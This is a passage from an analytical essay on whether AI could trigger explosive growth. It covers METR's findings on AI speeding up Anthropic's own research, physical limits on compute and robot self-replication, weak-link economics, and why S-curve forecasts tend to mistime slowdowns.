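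Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from quick Slack polls and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. But if the doubling were real, it would push the loop past Cunningham and colleagues' threshold unless the newer model scored at least 4.5 points higher on the ECI.

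The amount of code is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its staff were adopting eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made checking harder but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look successful. But METR accepts no payment for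 such work, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's own public risk report to have understated the acceleration.

The doubling also has other possible explanations. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists a one-off jump and developers tuning their models to the tests. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on computing power that is growing even faster than its capabilities. METR ruled out a faster rise in the computing power used for training, but AI systems that do research also need computing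 power to run. If a company multiplies its research labour many times and progress only doubles, returns may be diminishing.

Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. METR's data show that AI now speeds up AI research, probably by a lot, but Anthropic kept adding chips and people, so the data don't show whether the speed-up would continue if it stopped. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in the result.

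### How much room is left

If the loop did become self-sustaining, its limits would determine how much AI could change before progress slowed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further effective compute could grow in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

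Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more efficient AI software could become by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a lifetime of learning and that training GPT-6 would take about 10<sup>29</sup>. If each operation were equally useful, the brain would be five orders of magnitude more efficient. AI could become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. They add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for better data and algorithms, which gives a range of 9 to 17, and take the midpoint, 13. The figure for GPT-6 was a guess made before the model existed, and the allowance for improving on the brain accounts for more than half the total.

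The estimate for chips is based on firmer physics. Chips now perform about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bit erasures per joule, and Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per operation. Efficiency could therefore improve three-million-fold, or a little over six orders of magnitude. Present types of chip could provide only about two of those orders of magnitude, while reversible computing might allow more than six.

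Energy limits the number of chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so its share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth might supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Together, these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more, and collecting the Sun's whole output from space would add another nine. Davidson and colleagues leave out waste heat. By the earlier formula for Earth's warming, even ideal black solar panels delivering 3,000 times today's energy would warm the planet by about 10 °C.

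Recent growth rates give a sense of how far away these ceilings are. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year algorithms have become about three times as efficient, computing power per dollar has grown 1.5-fold, and hardware investment has grown 2.5-fold.

| Source of growth | Headroom, in orders of magnitude | Growth per year | Years to the ceiling at that rate |
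|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 3× | 27 |
| Better chips | 6 | 1.5× | 34 |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | 5 | 2.5× | 13 |
| More chips, with the Sun's whole output | 14 | 2.5× | 35 |

The units of the ceilings and the trends match only loosely. For chips, the ceiling is in operations per joule, but the trend is in operations per dollar. For chip production, the ceiling is in energy, but the trend is in money spent. The software estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. Software would reach its ceiling in 19 years with 9 orders of magnitude of headroom, and in 36 years with 17 orders of magnitude. Some studies find that efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would shorten the estimate from 27 years to 17.

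Investment is the least likely to keep up its pace of growth. If it grew by five orders of magnitude from even a billion dollars a year, far less than AI companies already spend, it would roughly equal the world's present annual output. Chip production could therefore reach its ceiling in 13 years only if the economy grew enormously or computing hardware became much cheaper to build.

Even without any acceleration, the trends together multiply effective compute by about 11 a year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10, which compounds to a factor of ten billion over a decade. If investment stopped growing but hardware and software kept improving by a combined factor of about four a year, an AI job that now costs a billion dollars would cost about a thousand dollars after ten years. How much more capable AI would become is less certain. Genewein and colleagues consider both exponential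 and linear growth in capability plausible. Like Ord, they expect something to slow growth long before a singularity, but they say nobody knows when.

A software explosion could use up its headroom much sooner, but the time depends heavily on ρ. If AI systems take over all the research and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, gaining thirteen orders of magnitude takes about three and a half years when ρ is 1, nine months when it is 1.2, and 250 years when it is 0.83, the estimate from chess. The nine-month figure is unrealistically short because the last doubling would have to take about six hours, and the generation time is unlikely to fall that far.

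Software progress might also stall early if computing power doesn't grow with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent advances in algorithms help most in very large training runs. In the extreme case, the size of a training run limits how much it can benefit from better algorithms, and further advances achieve nothing until companies have more computing power. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips could not then reach the 13 orders of magnitude.

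### Whether faster AI research would improve everything else

More effective compute does not necessarily make AI better at every kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI research could speed itself up with narrow capabilities alone. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term and expect it to favour work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. Naam thinks AI is already superhuman in some of these fields.

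In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that automated AI research would not quickly lead to AI that excels at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed thinks AI systems confined to a data centre would improve their test scores without getting much better at tasks they could not practise. Programmers have left a vast store of code to learn from, but for most jobs the written record contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning a job from such a record to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

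Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't help if the data don't exist. Some information, such as what customers will buy, becomes available only once a product is on the market. Simulations may not help either, because the AI would have no way of knowing whether they were right. Even in programming, automatic graders are sometimes wrong. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software.

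Hanson has a related doubt. He suspects that fast learners mostly have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks that an AI could discover and apply everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow system might instead find a way to learn from very few examples while already in use. It could then pick up new jobs quickly once it had access to them. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, though they might need far fewer than they would to teach every job separately.

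Even an AI that learned quickly would have to wait for some results. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist expects AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution but not to bring the growth that many in Silicon Valley predict. Even if AI invents many cancer drugs, he says, each would still have to go through years of clinical trials.

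## How fast the physical economy could change, and what would hold it back

Clinical trials are slow partly because patients take time to recover or fall ill, and more computing power wouldn't change that. Much of the rest of the economy also depends on physical work, such as digging mines and building power stations. AI could speed this work up enormously only if machines did it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how robots might build factories that make more and better robots, so that physical output would grow faster and faster.

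Forethought expects this "industrial explosion" to begin after an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. Office work produces documents and meeting notes that AI systems can learn from, but data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. The feedback loop also takes longer. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after perfecting the design.

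### From directed workers to tiny machines

In the first stage, AI systems tell human workers what to do. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system follow the job and give advice, while other systems reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates that better guidance could double the output of an average worker, and better management could triple the output of an average firm. People who had lost office jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes could increase physical output roughly tenfold. The estimate relies on the gap between average and top performers today, and it probably double-counts some gains, since the best firms tend to have the best workers.

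People can only work so efficiently, so further growth needs a second stage, in which robots replace them. A whole network of factories would copy the robots, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human workers, but more specialised designs would probably replace them.

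The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small objects are faster to build than large ones, partly because their greater surface area relative to volume lets them absorb materials more quickly. Bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms for the same reason. This stage is the most speculative, but the estimate of how fast robots would initially multiply doesn't depend on it.

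### A year to double

Forethought thinks the number of robots might double in about a year with present physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines. It reaches this estimate in two ways.

One way to estimate how fast the physical economy could grow is to ask how fast today's factories could copy themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If they had produced only new buildings and equipment, they would have duplicated their stock in about two years. This estimate is too optimistic in some respects, since complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour makes up about half the cost. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI management might make them two to four times as productive. Forethought concludes that doubling the stock would take a year or less.

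The other way is to ask how soon a robot would earn back its price. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as the average person would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the factory's cost is spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, which would multiply the factory's share of the robot's cost by ten. Building a factory in weeks instead of the usual one to two years would also cost far more. These corrections raise the doubling time to one or two years, though cheap AI planning and design might halve it.

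Forethought gives the second method less weight because it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would probably fall if many robots entered the labour market. The appendix containing both calculations gives a vaguer final figure than the main text, "a few years" instead of one year. The table compares the estimate with other doubling times.

| What doubles | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Some bacteria | hours |
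| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | days |
| Rats in good conditions | about 6 weeks |
| Robots that build robots, estimate for present technology | about 1 year |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars during rapid growth | about 2 years |
| US factories, if they only copied themselves | about 2 years |
| The world's robots, most recent doubling | 6 years |
| World output, most recent doubling before 2020 | 19 years |

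The number of solar panels and smartphones could double every two years because the rest of the economy supplied the materials, electricity and workers. Robots that had to produce everything themselves would not have that help. Living things have a similar advantage over such robots. Fruit flies multiply in days only while they are supplied with food, and rats turn grain into more rats but can't make steel or microchips. Forethought uses living things to show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly, and takes days or weeks as the fastest that robots might ever double. That seems a fair bound on what physics allows, but it isn't much evidence about what engineers could achieve.

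### What experience would add

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. An experience curve relates the product's cost to the total number ever made. If robots became half as expensive to build, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Forethought found no reliable experience curve for robots. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production, and Forethought expects robot costs to halve after one to five.

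Growth would then be superexponential. With three doublings, the exponent r in the earlier growth equation is 1 + 1/3. If the first doubling time is a year, the formula reaches infinity in a little over four years. Either a minimum doubling time or a ceiling on the number of robots would have to stop this growth.

Forethought estimates a maximum of about 100 trillion humanoid robots, assuming they run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth and use 100 watts each, like a human body. Together they would use about 500 times as much energy as humanity does now. People had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought made the estimate, so the number could double 30 times before reaching the maximum. The table shows how long these doublings would take if the first took a year and none took less than six weeks, the time a rat population needs to double.

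| Doublings needed before the growth rate doubles | Years from 100,000 robots to 100 trillion |
|---|---|
| Growth rate never rises | 30 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |

Experience would therefore shorten the process by decades, and the steepness of the curve matters much less than whether there is one. Forethought's own extrapolation is badly wrong without a minimum doubling time. By the time robots reach the ceiling, their number doubles every few days on its most cautious assumptions and in less than a second on its boldest.

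The table also assumes that everything else robots need becomes cheaper as quickly as they do. Forethought admits that if some type of factory, machine or infrastructure improved more slowly, it could hold back all the others.

### How a single slow input limits the whole

A short formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that output depends equally on two inputs, A and B, and that having more of one only partly makes up for having less of the other:

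output = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B)

A might be thinking and B building. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by a third, and increasing A tenfold raises it to about 1.8. If A becomes infinite, 1/A falls to zero and output is 2. In the same way, someone who covers the first half of a journey instantly and the second half at the usual speed still needs half the usual time.

Spending also shifts towards the scarce input. B accounts for half of all spending at the start and 91% once A has grown tenfold. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that sectors where productivity barely improves take up a growing share of the economy. Computers have done arithmetic vastly faster than people for decades, but this didn't set off explosive growth, partly because arithmetic wasn't the only thing in short supply.

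Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest form of automation and found that a few essential tasks that are hard to improve could keep growth modest, even if machines did nearly everything else. But growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

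Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". As in Tadepalli's model, σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is 0.5 in the formula above, and Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs became unlimited and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

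Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even infinitely productive programming would raise output by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI takes over all the thinking people do at work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output then rises by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

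That result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make a similar calculation but let the people and equipment that automation frees move to the remaining tasks. In the two-input example, moving everyone who produced A to B would double B and raise output fourfold instead of twofold. The table shows how much difference this reallocation makes.

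| Share of work not yet automated | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 2.7× | 2× | 4× |
| 10% | 2.7× | 27× | 10× | 100× |
| 1% | 7× | 720× | 100× | 10,000× |

The truth is probably between the extremes, since an accountant who loses their job can't immediately become a surgeon or an electrician. A hundredfold increase could also take a long time. Over 17 years, it would mean growth of about 30% a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, but over a century it would mean less than 5% a year.

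### Slow and fast versions of the weak-link economy

In a study of weak links in the US economy's history, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Growth came mostly from moving more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster.

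But their data on automation are shaky. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades. If the true pace was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the same rate as they have in private business overall, and annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

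Weak links slow even the second version. A simplified form of it follows the earlier growth equation with r at about 2 and k at 4.2%, and reaches infinity in 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years, because most of the acceleration comes only after machines have taken over the last few tasks.

If machines could never do 5% of tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. By their formula, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, automating the other 95% would multiply output less than fourfold, or about 70-fold if everyone moved into the remaining 5%. A shortage of workers such as nurses or electricians would then hold back growth while the economy was still far from any physical limit.

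Some effects of AI could be fast even if output grew slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link breaks a chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at software might add little to output but could still do great damage if somebody used it to hack the financial system.

### Whether every bottleneck gives way in the end

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens if AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of that work or an unlimited rise in its price. His examples include producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure. Other work, perhaps including literature and hospitality, is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays fixed.

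In Restrepo's model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If people alone did one bottleneck task while everything else expanded, the task would become so valuable that automating it would be worth almost any cost. Once computers have taken on all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does the science, that growth rate is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, with β at 2 and computing power growing by 20% a year, output would grow by about 30% a year.

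Restrepo's conclusion that there need not be a singularity depends on his assumption that computing power grows at a constant rate. If a richer economy built computers faster, growth could keep accelerating. Even without a singularity, growth of 30% a year would count as explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

His model also assumes that computers can control machines well enough to do physical work, and it includes the energy for this in the computing budget. Bara (2025) questions this assumption in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find effortless, such as walking and grasping, can take far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara therefore supposes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of mental work.

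In his example, computing power grows by about 22% a year. Computers could replace all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92 years. Much of that delay comes from the slow growth he assumes. If the hardware trends that Genewein and colleagues report continued, computers could replace the physical work after 14 years.

Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate. In his model these tasks slow growth but don't stop it, because more thinking can always make up for less building. If thinking and building carry equal weight and the workforce stays the same, output grows about half as fast as computing power. If σ were below 1, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, output would level off unless people became better at the physical tasks.

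### What was in short supply in 2026

According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) tracked 93 large AI data centres for its World Energy Outlook, and their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts by September 2026. That is a doubling about every seven months, faster than the robot growth Forethought describes.

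At that pace, these sites would need less than two years to match the 120 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives for all the world's data centres. But the IEA's main scenario has the electricity use of all data centres only doubling, to 1,000 terawatt-hours, by 2030. World electricity demand is growing more slowly still. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) gives a projected rate of 3.6% a year through the decade, at which demand would take about 20 years to double. A small industry can grow very fast by drawing on a large economy, but as it gets bigger, its growth depends more on how fast its suppliers grow.

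Asianet Newsable reports that several inputs are already scarce:

- Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply at their peak, and the IEA doubts that all of them will go ahead.
- Factories cannot keep up with demand for memory chips or for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit.
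- Power equipment is also short, and the IEA expects all these supply bottlenecks to last for years.

According to Tom's Hardware, a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, about as long as a large data centre, but work on transmission lines can take three to five times longer. Some companies avoid the wait by generating electricity on site with jet engines, but these are scarce because manufacturers are short of turbine blades.

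All these constraints limit the speed of growth. Even after doubling, data centres would use only about 0.6% as much energy as the world uses today, so they are far from a physical ceiling. The shortages show that the supply of capital goods lags several years behind a sudden rise in demand. They are weaker evidence of how long the lag would last if robots could build transformers and chip factories, because people still did most of that work in 2026.

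### Whether growth has already peaked

Vinding (2017) suggests in *The future of growth* that the fastest growth in history may already be over. World output grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s. It has since doubled three times, and growth has fallen to around 3%. Vinding says that in all earlier history, three doublings brought faster growth, apart from brief fluctuations. Progress in computing also seems to have been fastest between about 1990 and 2005. Because physical limits must bring growth close to zero fairly soon by cosmic standards, he thinks the present slowdown could be the start of that decline.

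Vinding gives this outcome a "non-trivial" probability, though he doesn't claim it is the most likely one. He also takes seriously Hanson's idea of a new era in which the economy doubles every couple of weeks. He estimates that such an era could bring as much growth in less than 30 years as the present rate would in 3,000, and that growth would then fall to near zero within a century or two.

The slowdown in growth since the 1960s is evidence against a smooth acceleration, as is the failure of Roodman's model to match recent growth. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Alexander, link the slowdown to slower population growth, which AI workers could make up for. The figures fit both this explanation, which doesn't involve approaching a ceiling, and Vinding's.

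### What would settle the matter

Erdil and Besiroglu think that widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by 2100. One of their arguments is that economies could then invest in more AI workers, as they now invest in machines. Given US estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, growth would be hyperbolic even if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by only about 60% with technology unchanged.

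Another argument requires no new technology. By one estimate, enough computing to match a human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If that computing could do an average American worker's job, an economy that invested 20% of its income could grow by 30% a year. But matching a brain may take ten times as much computing, which would make explosive growth unlikely at those prices. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. Adding Forethought's figure of $100,000 for a robot would have a similar effect.

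Both arguments assume that AI can do nearly all economic tasks, including physical ones. In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that land and energy could still be bottlenecks, but object that people who cite such limits rarely calculate how much growth they would allow. Regulation could deliberately add another bottleneck, for example by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and mention that smugglers took machinery out of England during the Industrial Revolution despite an export ban. That is a weak precedent, because England wanted to keep the technology for itself and never tried to stop its own factories from using it.

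Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Forecasts also differ on when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts it sooner, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones.

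A better measurement of σ would help. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti show that this differs from σ, because firms also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. Estimates that include this response make individual tasks look easier to replace than they are. The share of work that resists automation matters just as much, and nobody can measure it before trying to automate everything.

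National growth figures could soon distinguish some of the scenarios. If machines throughout the economy were improving as fast as computers have, growth should exceed 6% by 2030. But in the slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will. Steady growth of 2% would therefore rule out a fast transition by a given date, but it wouldn't show that growth had peaked for good. World growth above 6% for several years would refute Vinding's suggestion.

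Data from factories and building sites could be informative earlier. Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how much the cost of robots falls with each doubling of production, or for how much faster AI-directed crews can build a factory. Shortages provide another test. If high prices for transformers and turbine blades led automated factories to expand supply within months, that would support the view that automation can remove bottlenecks. If grid connections still took many years after AI had taken over the design work and paperwork, Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario would look more likely.

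## Why the timing and character of such a change are hard to foresee

Factory data and shortages can show how an economy is growing now, but not when growth will take off or level out. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of its ceiling, a quantity that would otherwise grow 3% a year grows 2.97%. Economic statistics are nowhere near accurate enough to reveal that difference.

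The gap in level is just as small at first. When a logistic curve is at 1% of its ceiling, its initial exponential is only 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling the exponential is 11% higher, and at half the ceiling it is twice as high. If measurements can be off by 10%, the effect of the ceiling can't be detected until the quantity is about a tenth of the way up. Growing from there to the halfway point takes about as long as 3.2 of the original doublings, which is 73 years for something that starts out growing at 3% a year. For METR's time horizon, which has been doubling every 131 days, it would be only about 14 months.

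### What early data reveal

Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about what will later slow growth, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. Three perfect measurements determine a logistic curve, but real growth need not be logistic. If growth is purely exponential until a quantity reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows, even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point could not show whether the ceiling is low or high.

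One example is a pair of simulated epidemics in which a tenth of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation time. In one epidemic, 80% of the larger group is immune, and in the other nobody in that group is. Case numbers are the same for 18 days and then diverge sharply. A forecaster with only the first 18 days of data would have to make the same forecast for both.

Alain Debecker and the physicist Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data to test how much data a forecaster needs. Their rule of thumb, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994), is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. Because the rule requires data up to the midpoint, it doesn't help a forecaster who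 wants to know beforehand whether the midpoint is near.

The errors also tend to go in one direction, with growth predicted to level off too early and too low. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. Modis, who had fitted at least 15,000 curves, compensated by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues found that the fitted turning point tends to fall close to the date of the forecast, and the fitted ceiling close to twice the current level. They see the same bias in predictions about oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production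 kept rising.

Epidemics are a more demanding test, because researchers understand fairly well why they end. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fits logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from March 2020. The forecasts depended heavily on the last day of data, although every curve explained more than 99% of the variation in the cases so far. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, used a more flexible S-curve and put the final number of cases in the United States at 1.76 million, but the country eventually reported more than 100 million.

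Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's figures up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. Across the whole range of settings consistent with the data, cases peaked in only 26% of forecasts and kept growing, though more slowly, in the rest. The real peak came around 18 April, but this doesn't make the forecast wrong, because Spain tightened its lockdown the day after the data ended. When the researchers repeated the exercise with error-free data from their own model, the possible outcomes still ranged from control to continued growth. They also caution that a bend in the curve doesn't prove a peak is approaching, because growth may be settling into a slower exponential.

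### Small differences in feedback, large differences in date

Predicting when an acceleration will happen is equally hard. The table uses the earlier equation, dA/dt = 0.03A<sup>r</sup>, in which A starts at 1 and at first grows by 3% a year, whatever the exponent r.

| Exponent r | Level after 10 years | Growth rate after 10 years | Years until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 3.0% | never |
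| 1.1 | 1.36 | 3.1% | 333 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 3.5% | 67 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 4.3% | 33 |

After a decade, the quantity that reaches infinity in 33 years is only 6% larger than the one that never does, and a bad recession could hide a gap of that size. The date is most sensitive to r when feedback is weak. Raising r from 1.1 to 1.2, for example, cuts the time to reach infinity from 333 years to 167.

A longer record narrows the range for r only if we assume r stays constant. Von Foerster and colleagues had nearly two thousand years of population data, but the feedback they relied on weakened within about a decade. As Ord argued, measurements cover only the levels growth has already reached.

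### Modis and the tenfold rise

Modis nevertheless thinks S-curves support one firm forecast. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) replies to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who holds that many technological trends are close to the "knee" of an exponential, where growth begins to look explosive. Modis argues that every such trend is the early part of an S-curve, and that the knee must lie in a narrow band of that curve.

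The band runs from 10% to about 13% of the ceiling. Modis says growth below 10% can't seriously affect society, and compares it to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. At about 13%, the exponential is 15% above the S-curve, and the difference is hard to overlook. A trend that already matters but still looks exponential must therefore be within this band. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, a short version of the argument, Modis concludes that such a trend can grow only another seven- to tenfold, and says he knows of none for which that would be worrying. His historical examples widen the band slightly. For example, he puts the knee of American oil production at 7% of its ceiling, which leaves room for a 14-fold rise.

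If headroom were that small, there would be much less to worry about. In the earlier example with r = 2 and a ceiling of ten, growth that started at 3% a year never went above 7.5%.

But Modis concedes that an exponential has no knee. On an ordinary chart it seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge wherever the chart ends, and on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. He therefore defines the knee by its effect on society and assumes that a serious effect requires a tenth of the ceiling. Nothing about growth makes this true, and COVID-19 is a counterexample. By the end of May 2020, schools in the United States had closed, more than 100,000 people had died, and the country had reported about 1.76 million cases. By Modis's reasoning, the final total should have been at most about 18 million, but those 1.76 million were less than 2% of the cases the country would eventually report.

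The argument also holds only if each S-curve is the last, or is at least followed by a pause. S-curves often come in series. Italy, for example, built its railways in three waves. Modis replies that growth is slow between waves, and that the waves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. That is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on the larger curve's ceiling, which is even harder to estimate. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population since 1900, and it flattens out this century. When he fitted one to the figures since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, more than a hundred times the first curve's ceiling.

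The pauses don't always come, either. Modis expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He thought it wouldn't rise further until roads, schools and incomes caught up. By 2022 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. Only about a tenth of humanity lives in the United States and the European Union, so the share elsewhere must have been well above 33%. His forecast for AIDS was more accurate. A curve he fitted to data up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3% of American deaths, and the real share levelled off near that in the mid-1990s.

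### Slowdowns called too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander collects cases where forecasters predicted a levelling-off too soon. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook showed additions of solar power about to flatten, but they kept growing. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to stabilise in countries where they then kept falling.

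These cases show that people often predict slowdowns mistakenly, but not that they do so more often than they extrapolate trends for too long. Alexander chose the cases as a "hall of fame" of mistaken slowdowns, and someone else could as easily collect failed extrapolations, starting with von Foerster's.

The paper Alexander puts first is by Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. In February 2026 they fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, so if the curve was right, progress should already have been slowing. Alexander points out that the next model released landed far above the curve.

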